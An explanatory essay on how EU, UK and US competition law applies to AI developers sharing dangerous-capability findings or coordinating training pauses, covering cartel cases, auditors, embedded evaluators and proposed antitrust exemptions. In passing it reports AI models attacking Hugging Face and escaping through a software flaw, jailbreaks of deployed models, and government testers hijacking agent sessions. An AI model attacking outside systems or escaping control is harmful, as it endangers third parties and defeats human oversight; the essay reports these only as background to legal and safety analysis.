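The system at issue sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, where it helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. According to the European Commission's summary of the decision (2021), the companies agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks with an effective range of 10,000 kilometres. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would consume. The conduct lasted until 1 October 2014.

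If such a tank held 16 litres, a car could use 1.6 litres per 1,000 kilometres. A company that wanted to sell a cleaner car could have fitted a 32-litre tank and used twice as much over the same distance. After the agreement, each company knew that the others would not try this. The Commission, as quoted by DieselNet, said the companies had "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on cleaning beyond the legal requirements.

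The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object, so it did not have to show that the cars had polluted more or cost more. This was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. The fines totalled €875,189,000, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Volkswagen had to pay close to €500 million and BMW close to €375 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was new. All the companies admitted their part and settled.

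Much of their technical work was lawful. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) identifies three projects that raised no concerns because they either did not restrict competition or made it work better. The last column of the table lists comparable work that A, B and C might do.

| What the carmakers did | The Commission's view | Comparable conduct by AI developers |
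|---|---|---|
| Standardised the opening through which drivers fill the AdBlue tank | No concern | Adopting one format for safety reports |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | No concern | Setting quality standards for pathogen tests |
| Jointly developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | No concern | Building a filter for dangerous requests together |
| Agreed on tank sizes and ranges, and on expected consumption | Illegal by object | Agreeing how strong the filters will be and that nobody will exceed that level |

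The Commission had also accused the companies of colluding over particle filters for petrol cars. It dropped that allegation because it did not have enough evidence, as the law firm Ashurst notes.

Developers can therefore agree on a minimum level of safety much more easily than on a common level. Suppose A, B and C promise that their filters will block at least 95% of dangerous requests. C can still block 99% and advertise it. If they promise to stop at 95%, perhaps because stronger filters annoy scientists who ask harmless questions, they repeat the carmakers' offence. Even without such a promise, they could come close to committing that offence if each told the others how far above the minimum it planned to go.

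The decision is less helpful on whether AI developers may agree to pause, because the carmakers held back a safeguard, whereas a pause would hold back a dangerous product. But both kinds of agreement limit technical development, and Article 101 does not distinguish between development that regulators welcome and development they consider dangerous.

### Safety standards as sustainability agreements

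The Commission's guidelines also contain a chapter on sustainability agreements, which may allow developers to share some findings. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* (2023) notes that the Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include social objectives, such as labour and human rights. Protecting people from epidemics might count as such an objective, though the Commission has not applied the chapter to AI safety.

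If it does fit, a common standard is unlikely to cause concern when it meets six requirements. Any interested competitor must be able to help develop it, and outsiders must not have to follow it. Those who adopt it must be free to apply a higher standard, exchange no more sensitive information than they need, and give others fair access to the result. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must be 20% or less.

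A shared method for testing models could meet all of these. A promise not to release a model that fails the tests is less likely to, because customers would lose a product they might have wanted and the leading developers surely have more than 20% of the market. If it did not, the companies would have to rely on the four conditions instead.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined a wider range of proposals in a 2021 article, also called *AI & Antitrust*, which focuses on EU law. The proposals range from sharing unusually large profits to promising, as OpenAI's Charter does, to assist a competitor instead of racing it. Hua and Belfield concluded that some of these strategies could conflict with competition law and that good intentions do not protect developers. Wherever they found a conflict, they suggested practical steps to reduce or remove it, so that most developers could redesign the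 cooperation instead of abandoning it.

The carmakers' case supports that advice, since the companies could have kept most of their joint engineering if they had left out the tank sizes. But Hua and Belfield wrote before *Superleague* and *Banco BPN*, so a developer that relied on their article today would underestimate the risk of private exchanges. The developer would also miss the new chapter on sustainability.

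### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, does not require A to tell B anything. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. Felstead sees the Act as a coordinated way to raise safety practices across the industry, because every developer has to meet the same requirements without negotiating them with its competitors.

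The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with these duties. It recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but does not require developers to tell competitors about a finding. Neither the code nor the Act contains an exemption from Article 101. The Act even requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to pass on information that might interest competition authorities.

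Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, wrote that Amodei had asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver when Europe had already put much of this into law. That is a fair point about evaluation, but the EU has not enacted the waiver.

The Act may also not cover the model that worries A, which is unreleased. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argued in September 2026 that internal research models and pre-market tests are generally outside the Act's scope. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts says that carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be lawful if they do not make it harder for other companies to enter the market or expand. He distinguishes these discussions from coordination that limits output or protects established companies.

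### British law and the environmental model

The United Kingdom kept almost the same rules after leaving the EU. The Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 covers agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition in the UK, with the same four conditions for exemption. British courts generally follow principles that the Court of Justice laid down before the end of 2020, including those in *T-Mobile Netherlands* and *Wouters*, though they can depart from them for certain reasons. *Superleague* and *Banco BPN* came later and do not bind British courts. A could argue in a British court that public-interest reasons can justify even a restriction by object, but the older cases give that argument little support.

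Individuals risk prison under British competition law, but not under EU law. The Enterprise Act 2002 makes it a crime to agree with a competitor to limit supply, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence does not apply if the companies publish the details of the agreement in an official gazette before carrying it out. Publication would protect A's executives from prosecution, but A could still be fined.

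The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces these rules, already makes special arrangements for climate change. Under its October 2023 guidance on environmental agreements between competitors, companies must show, for most such agreements, a sufficient benefit to the customers the agreement affects. For agreements that fight climate change, they may count the benefit to everyone in the UK. In the invented example above, a pause that reduced the chance of an attack by 1 in 2,000 would qualify only if the companies could count benefits in this wider way.

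The CMA also offers to discuss planned environmental agreements informally. If the companies tell it everything relevant and deal with any concerns it raises, it does not expect to fine them later, though customers could still sue. A similar policy for AI safety would let A show its draft to an official before showing it to B and C, and the CMA could adopt one without new legislation.

The comparison is weaker for the terms the companies would agree to. Environmental agreements typically commit companies to buy cleaner materials or phase out a polluting process while they continue selling, whereas a pause stops sales. The guidance does not cover public health or other social aims, so A cannot rely on it as it stands.

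The CMA has also punished conduct like that in the AdBlue case. In April 2025 it fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies almost £78 million over the recycling of old cars. Among other things, the carmakers had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required. If A, B and C agreed not to advertise their safety scores, to avoid frightening the public, they would also risk a fine.

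### What the authorities said in 2026

Amodei's call for a slowdown drew quick reactions in Brussels, but none approved a joint pause. On 16 September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). A company would take a risk by relying on her support, because political encouragement is no defence under Article 101 if companies remain free to decide for themselves.

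The next day the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, took a different line. Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, reports that she raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. According to his headline, she said that competition reduces the danger, which is nearly the opposite of A's argument that competition makes it hard to stop.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided the question of pace. According to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, he said the Commission was enforcing the AI Act and had sent its first requests for information, and that companies had to prove their services were safe. He did not know of any approach from Anthropic about its proposal.

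The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is not known to have taken a public position on safety cooperation between developers. National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets* describes a discussion paper which warned that AI agents might collude or exchange information without their owners' knowledge. On 24 November 2026, when Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain, the CMA reminded businesses that consumer law applies to such products. Its *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) also mentions joint work with the regulators of data protection, financial services and communications, but it concerns how companies treat their customers, not what they may tell their rivals.

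## Passing findings through an auditor or a government

A could give its finding to an auditor or a government agency, which would then warn B and C, instead of writing to them directly. A go-between can keep A's scores and dates from its competitors, but it does not protect companies from competition law if they use it to agree on a pause.

### Hub-and-spoke agreements

In a hub-and-spoke agreement, competitors coordinate through someone they all deal with, such as a retailer or a consultant. Lawyers call this common contact the hub, its dealings with each competitor the spokes, and the understanding among the competitors the rim. There is no rim, and so no agreement between rivals, if an auditor separately advises A, B and C to pause and each follows the advice for its own reasons.

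In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the hub was the largest toy retailer in the United States. Warehouse clubs such as Costco had started selling toys at lower prices, and Toys "R" Us pressed the leading manufacturers to stop supplying the clubs with the toys it stocked. No manufacturer wanted to give up a growing market while its competitors stayed in it, so Toys "R" Us assured each one that the others were making the same commitment. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed with one another to boycott the clubs.

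In the Apple e-books case (2015), an appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among publishers, although it was not a publisher itself. Amazon had been selling many new e-books for $9.99, which publishers considered too low. Before launching the iPad in 2010, Apple offered the large publishers contracts that let them set retail prices themselves, usually up to $12.99 or $14.99. Apple could match any lower price elsewhere, which gave the publishers a strong reason to impose the same system on Amazon. Apple also kept each publisher informed of how many others were joining. Five signed, and e-book prices rose.

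In the middle range of the invented game, B is in much the same position as a toy manufacturer, because it will pause only if it expects C to pause. An auditor that told B "C will pause if you do" would supply the missing agreement between the rivals, and could be liable along with the developers.

European law reaches similar results. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that sold no chemicals but had organised meetings for a cartel of chemical makers. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court held that a company can be responsible for what an outside contractor passes to competitors if the company could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk. A should therefore not give its resumption date to an auditor that also advises B, unless the auditor has promised to keep the date confidential.

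### One auditor for all three developers

Under the mutual-auditor version of coordinated pausing, A, B and C would hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. The companies would still have an agreement even though the auditor decides, because their advance promises to obey would form the rim that links competitors in a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

An independent auditor with a published test still improves the arrangement, because A cannot invent a failure to hold B back. Announcing only a pass or fail keeps A's score private, but it can still reveal other information. If the auditor announces only that one of the three models has failed, B knows that its own model passed and can infer that the failure was A's or C's. Announcing a failure for an unreleased model also reveals that the model exists. The auditor could limit this by testing every developer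 on fixed dates, even those without a new model.

These ratings are judgements based on the cases, as no court has considered such an auditor.

| What the developers have agreed | What the auditor reveals | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each hires the auditor separately and decides alone | Each result, only to the developer concerned | Low |
| Nothing; each consents separately to publication | Pass or fail, to everyone at once | Low |
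| Nobody will release a model that fails | Pass or fail | Moderate to high |
| All will pause if any model fails | Pass or fail | High |
| Nothing in writing, but they pause after the auditor tells each what the others intend | The developers' intentions | High |

Publishing the results without any agreement would probably suit A best. B would get a more credible warning than one from a competitor. The auditor could also confirm publicly that A had stopped training, which B cannot see for itself, but A would remain free to resume the next day.

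### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outsiders who could give such confirmation. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that this step, unlike shared limits on development, requires no coordination between competitors.

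In October, Anthropic gave this access to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (Reuters, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi concludes that these agreements fall well short of Altman's promise.

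| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Separate, narrower tasks; METR looks for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Access | Company computers, offices and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data and records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | OpenAI approves the staff Apollo may question in depth |
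| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Apollo will publish two reports, subject to redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

None of the published terms gives an evaluator the right to brief a competitor privately. B would therefore learn of A's finding when the public did, which is good for A's legal position but could be slow. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, needed three visits to investigate, and received a more complete set of records only on the last. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also reports that the evaluators made some of their decisions about what to include partly because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting them in.

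The developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the companies were discussing in October whether to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the risk concerns competition law as well as trade secrets. With one careless remark, an evaluator who knew both training schedules could become a hub through which the rivals share information. METR would be safer with separate teams and a rule against discussing one client's plans with the other.

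The evaluators' independence also affects how far B can trust their reports. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. The American Conservative points to METR's funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties might make B hesitate to accept METR as a judge of its models, though they do not show that METR's findings are wrong. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. An assessor might then fail to notice that a declared pause was mostly not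 carried out. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Asking for a law, taking a hint and obeying an order

Antitrust law allows the three developers to jointly ask the government to make them pause. The doctrine that protects such requests, *Noerr-Pennington*, is named after two Supreme Court decisions. In the 1961 case, railway companies campaigned for laws that would hurt competing trucking companies, and the Court held that antitrust law does not forbid such a campaign even if its purpose is to weaken competition. In 1965 it confirmed that requests to government officials are also protected. The doctrine does not cover a sham, in which a company uses the official process itself to obstruct a rival and does not care about the outcome.

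A, B and C could therefore jointly draft a bill requiring every frontier developer to pause after a failed pathogen test, but, like the trial lawyers, they could not jointly stop work in the meantime. A court may also admit their discussions about the bill as evidence of their intent in other conduct, so comparing training schedules at a meeting about legislation would be risky.

Encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s large oil companies ran programmes to buy up surplus gasoline in the Midwest and keep the price from falling. They argued that federal officials had known of the programmes and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", the companies would have had no immunity. Congress had provided a formal procedure for approving such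 programmes, and the companies had not used it.

A company that obeys a binding order has not made an agreement with its competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic received first a voluntary request and then an order. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw that model and another, Mythos 5, voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawal. The government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off public access to both models worldwide because it could not immediately identify foreign users. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, about two weeks later.

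Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request, although it had not planned to. It could lawfully comply because it decided on its own. If it had first agreed with Google on how both would answer such requests, the White House's involvement would not have protected either company from liability under competition law.

Jassy's warning is also the closest public example of what A has in mind, since one developer's worry about another's model reached the second company through the government. The warning probably had a much greater effect than a private briefing would have. A may want that, but it cannot control what officials do with its finding, and they might begin by restricting A's own model. Companies can also use a government channel to report competitors' weaknesses for commercial reasons. *Noerr-Pennington* would usually protect such reports,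 so officials have to test the claims themselves.

Alaga and Schuett's legal-requirement version therefore carries little competition risk, provided the law itself specifies when developers must stop and when they may resume. If the law required only a "reasonable" pause and the developers agreed among themselves on six months, the length of the pause would be their own agreement. Similarly, the EU Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that the competition rules do not apply to conduct that national law requires, but do apply where the law leaves companies room to compete.

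No American law requires such a pause. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, would require audits twice a year and reports of critical incidents to federal regulators. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing models before release. According to summaries from the time, neither proposal would make B stop because A's model had failed. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered "an early outline" of possible legislation, which included audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

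### What government bodies can receive and pass on

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the most suitable American recipient for A's finding. It tests models for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology and hacking under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows what the developer gets in return. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two previously unknown security flaws in it. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with another technique and could take over a user's session in about half of attempts.

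OpenAI describes CAISI's investigation of OpenAI's own product but does not describe CAISI warning other companies. aicentral claims in *The “Safety” Cartel* that test results are shared among the leading developers, but cites no source. If this were true, the developers would need to know who was receiving which results, because a government agency could pass on an unreleased model's score as easily as a consultant could.

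The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. OpenAI says it worked with the British and American bodies on, among other things, testing protections against biological misuse. In November 2024 the two governments published their first joint test of a model, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview and found that jailbreaks could get Claude to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Every developer could read the results, but the model had already been on sale for about four weeks, which would be too late for a warning meant to stop a rival's release.

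Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July 2026, is designed to pass warnings on. The Treasury Department leads it, with help from the Pentagon and the government's cybersecurity agencies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as helping federal agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix software flaws that advanced models discover. If A's model found a hole in a widely used operating system, Gold Eagle would be an obvious place to report it, but a pathogen protocol falls outside its purpose.

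A could give CAISI its test without asking it to pass on A's result. CAISI could then run the test on B's and C's models and tell each company only how its own model had performed. B would get the evidence most relevant to its decision and learn nothing about A's score or timetable. The arrangements are voluntary, so B would have to agree to provide its model. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers may submit a model for government review up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. B's model could be nearly finished by then, so B could still delay its release but would already have done most of the training.

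### Safety bodies that shut out competitors

A body that can certify models as safe can keep competitors out of the market. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler code that most states have adopted. Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, but only after a short delay. An executive of the leading manufacturer of such devices was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He helped write an inquiry about delays, and the committee's chairman answered with a letter suggesting that such delays were unsafe. The executive's company then had its sales staff show the letter to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing, because it had let the two men, both volunteers, speak in its name.

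*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association publishes and many governments adopt. The association was considering a proposal to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The steel companies argued that influencing a code that governments adopt was a form of petitioning. The Court refused to treat a private association as a legislature, especially when its members had a financial interest in the result.

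The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in autumn 2026, could face similar accusations. Its test might require a filter that users cannot remove. Developers of open models could not comply, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove the filter. Failing an open model for this reason might be justified if it can explain how to make a pathogen, but would be hard to justify if it is bad at biology. The authority would be in a stronger position if it tested for dangerous knowledge first and required protection only in models that have it. Mondaq advises companies to set rules on participation and governance and to check whether a collaboration excludes others. For a pathogen test, this could mean charging every developer the same fee, keeping competitors' employees out of individual decisions and allowing appeals.

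### The dispute over Project Glasswing

Critics have already accused one AI safety project, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, of excluding competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so that they could repair their systems first.

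Madhavi Singh criticised the project in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Singh argues that it could violate Section 1 because the partners share technical information and best practices in private, and also because the group may amount to a collective refusal to deal with companies outside it. For example, Google can secure its browser before rival browsers can do the same, and the security company CrowdStrike gains an advantage over smaller competitors. Singh also doubts the danger, recalling that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and that the expected large-scale harm never came.

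The partners gained a head start, but it is harder to show that they agreed to deny one to their rivals. A company may generally choose its customers. Anthropic selected the partners, and Singh gives no evidence that Google or CrowdStrike insisted on excluding anyone, as the toy manufacturers did with the warehouse clubs. The case against the project would be much stronger if a partner had made such an exclusion a condition of joining.

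Anthropic also had a plausible security reason. It warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Every additional user would have increased the chance of a leak. That risk explains why the group was small better than it explains who was chosen, since a small browser maker's customers need protection too. Anthropic later planned to expand access to about 200 partners, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. The expansion weakens the complaint about exclusivity but does not undo the first members' early advantage.

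The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, made a more general reply in a submission to the antitrust agencies. It argued that the important question is whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by excluding competitors or suppressing innovation, not whether companies formally coordinate. By that standard, Glasswing benefited millions of people if it repaired the software they use. A court would still want to know whether a wider group could have made the repairs at similar risk. Singh proposes government oversight of the project, with limits on its duration, the information partners exchange and their use of the model.

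A would invite the same criticism if it briefed only B and C. A small developer, D, might release a model with the same dangerous ability because nobody had warned it, or lose customers who had come to expect a test it could not run. A can publish the general method and offer the hazardous questions to any developer, including D, that passes a security check.

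## Existing exemptions and the dispute over a new one

When the Supreme Court ruled against the engineers in 1978, it told industries that consider competition dangerous to ask Congress for an exemption. Congress has granted a few since then, and the antitrust agencies (the Justice Department and the FTC) can also reassure companies without a new law. A could use some of these options for its first message, about the pathogen finding. Its other three messages are much harder to protect. In 2026, AI companies asked Washington for more protection.

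### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress later extended it to joint production. Courts must judge joint ventures covered by the Act under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule. If the companies notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff recovers only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. In the earlier example, the five million subscribers who lost $10 each would then receive about $50 million instead of $150 million.

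The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. A, B and C could therefore register a project to develop a pathogen test, though the government would publish their names and the project's aims.

The Act would not cover a pause if they added one to the project. It excludes most limits on the marketing or distribution of the participants' products, and a promise to delay a release is such a limit. It also excludes restrictions on the participants' other research, such as a promise to stop training, unless these are needed to protect the venture's secrets or results. Finally, it excludes information about sales, prices or marketing unless the project reasonably requires it, so A's return date would probably fall outside the Act.

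Since 2004 the Act has given similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. This protection does not cover the companies that take part in their work. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify, but its status would not protect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat or defences against it, or help each other deal with one, but only if they do so for cybersecurity. Unlike the agencies' 2014 statement, the Act creates a legal exemption, which companies can also use against private plaintiffs. OpenAI could have relied on it to send its rivals the technical details of the software flaw through which its models escaped in July 2026.

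The Act does not cover A's pathogen protocol, because the protocol endangers people rather than computer systems. It might cover the prompts that produced the protocol, because it protects information about ways of defeating a security control, and a court might accept that a model's safeguards are such a control. The Act would not cover A's return date, because it does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or information about "future competitive planning".

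The exemption is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it through 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk. Section 1706 of the House-passed version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the leaders of the armed services committees to keep that section in the final bill. In early December, the Act was still in force but due to expire within days, and the final bill was not ready.

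Section 1706 would add a definition of AI to the Act and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity. Extending the Act would therefore help developers that share software flaws, but not those that share biological findings.

### Review letters and lost guidelines

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the Department would sue. The Department replies in a business review letter, which gives its current intentions based on the facts it has received. The Department can change its mind later, and the letter does not stop a state or a subscriber from suing.

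The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by electricity companies, obtained such a letter in 2000. Under its proposed programme, members would exchange good practices and information about weaknesses in their computer systems, but would not discuss prices, capacity or future plans. The Department replied that it did not intend to challenge the programme, and the agencies drew on this letter when they wrote their 2014 statement.

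A could request a similar letter for a programme of pathogen tests. A review can take months, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. In July 2020 the Department told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it would not challenge their exchange of limited information about producing antibody treatments. Unlike A, which wants its rivals to produce less, those companies were trying to increase production.

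Until December 2024, A's lawyers could have started with the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from April 2000. The guidelines explained which agreements the agencies would condemn outright and how they would weigh the others. They also described two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally sue:

- The participants together held no more than 20% of each market that the collaboration affected.
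- In a research collaboration, at least three independent competitors had the resources and the incentive to do comparable research.

Three leading developers would probably have exceeded the 20% limit, but they might have qualified for the second zone if three other developers were working on similar models. Neither zone covered agreements illegal per se, so the guidelines would have helped A with a shared test but not with a broad pause.

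The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated, and their inquiry into a replacement had not produced one by 1 July 2026.

### Agreements for national defence

Among the existing laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to covering a pause. Section 708 lets companies make a "voluntary agreement" with the government's approval:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may threaten the national defence and invites companies to consult.
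2. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
3. The companies develop the agreement under government supervision, with records of their meetings, and the government publishes it.
4. A company that someone sues for carrying out the agreement can then use it as a defence, in criminal as well as civil cases.

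The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in August 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of protective equipment. No one has tested whether an agreement to produce less can also serve the national defence. A president who believed that AI might help terrorists start an epidemic could reasonably argue that such an agreement does. President Trump is unlikely to try, since he has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

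The table applies each instrument to A's messages. The entries are judgements, because no agency or court has dealt with such a case.

| Instrument | 1. Finding and test | 2. Pause and return date | 3. "Will you pause?" | 4. Joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 research Act | Rule of reason and single damages, within a notified project | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2015 cybersecurity Act | Exempt only for cyber threats | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
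| Business review letter | Good prospects | Poor prospects for a private message | Poor prospects | Some prospects for a minimum safety standard; poor for a general halt |
| Defense Production Act | Possible defence, if the agreement includes it | As for the finding | As for the finding, in supervised meetings | Possible defence, but untested |

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would cover all four messages, at least in part. One of its two exemptions would let companies exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk. The other would let them coordinate or make agreements to reduce such a risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing,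 or evaluation" of AI.

The bill's list of risks includes substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. It also includes AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers, and theft or threatening use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A's pathogen finding clearly belongs on the list.

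A could therefore send its first message with much less worry. To be protected as well, B would have to use the information for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses, such as passing A's test score to its sales staff.

The second message is less certain because B could use the return date to plan a launch. The bill's first exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. But that list omits the 2015 Act's ban on exchanging future competitive plans, and a court could conclude that Congress left it out on purpose.

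The third and fourth messages come under the second exemption, which has one extra condition. Before the companies begin a joint delay, they must give the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not need his approval. The bill sets no waiting period, maximum length or expiry date, so A, B and C could stop training the same day they send their notice. The government would have to keep the notice from the public, so subscribers might never learn why their next model was late.

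To qualify for the exemption, companies would still have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any other purpose. An agreement to hold back models that fail the pathogen test might qualify, but a promise to release nothing for a year probably would not, because it would also delay safe models and save the companies a lot of money.

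The bill's exemption would not necessarily spare developers a lawsuit. It is an affirmative defence, so a company raises it after being sued and carries the burden of proof. Plaintiffs would want to read executives' emails to find out whether the exempted purpose was really the only one. An email welcoming the chance to postpone an expensive training run could seriously damage the defence. Even the exchanges about Chinese copying might be hard to defend, since the developers taking part also want to protect their profits.

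The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause if the companies failed to prove their case, or if he showed that the pause was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Those risks include AI development by China that poses a threat, so an administration that opposed a slowdown could easily argue that an American pause would help Chinese developers catch up.

The sponsors say little about pauses. Sen. Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. It quotes 16 supporters, including Google and several AI safety groups, and none of them mentions delaying training or release. One supporter, Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, thinks the exemption is drafted well enough to limit the danger of rivals sharing information. The one-page summary from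 Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), says only that companies can share threat information and assistance. Its explanation of the notice mentions "coordinated action", but a reader could easily miss that this includes stopping the training of a model.

### Whether the text entered the defence bill

Reports from September 2026 suggest that the exemption was already in Congress's annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the legislation had been added to the bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier that year, although its headline describes only an attempt.

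The official documents contain proposals but no adopted text. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, offered a version for the House's defence bill on 18 June, and the House Rules Committee published it as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks submitted theirs in the Senate on 13 July. According to the Congressional Record pages that open with *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), the Senate ordered their amendment "to lie on the table", which keeps it available for a later vote.

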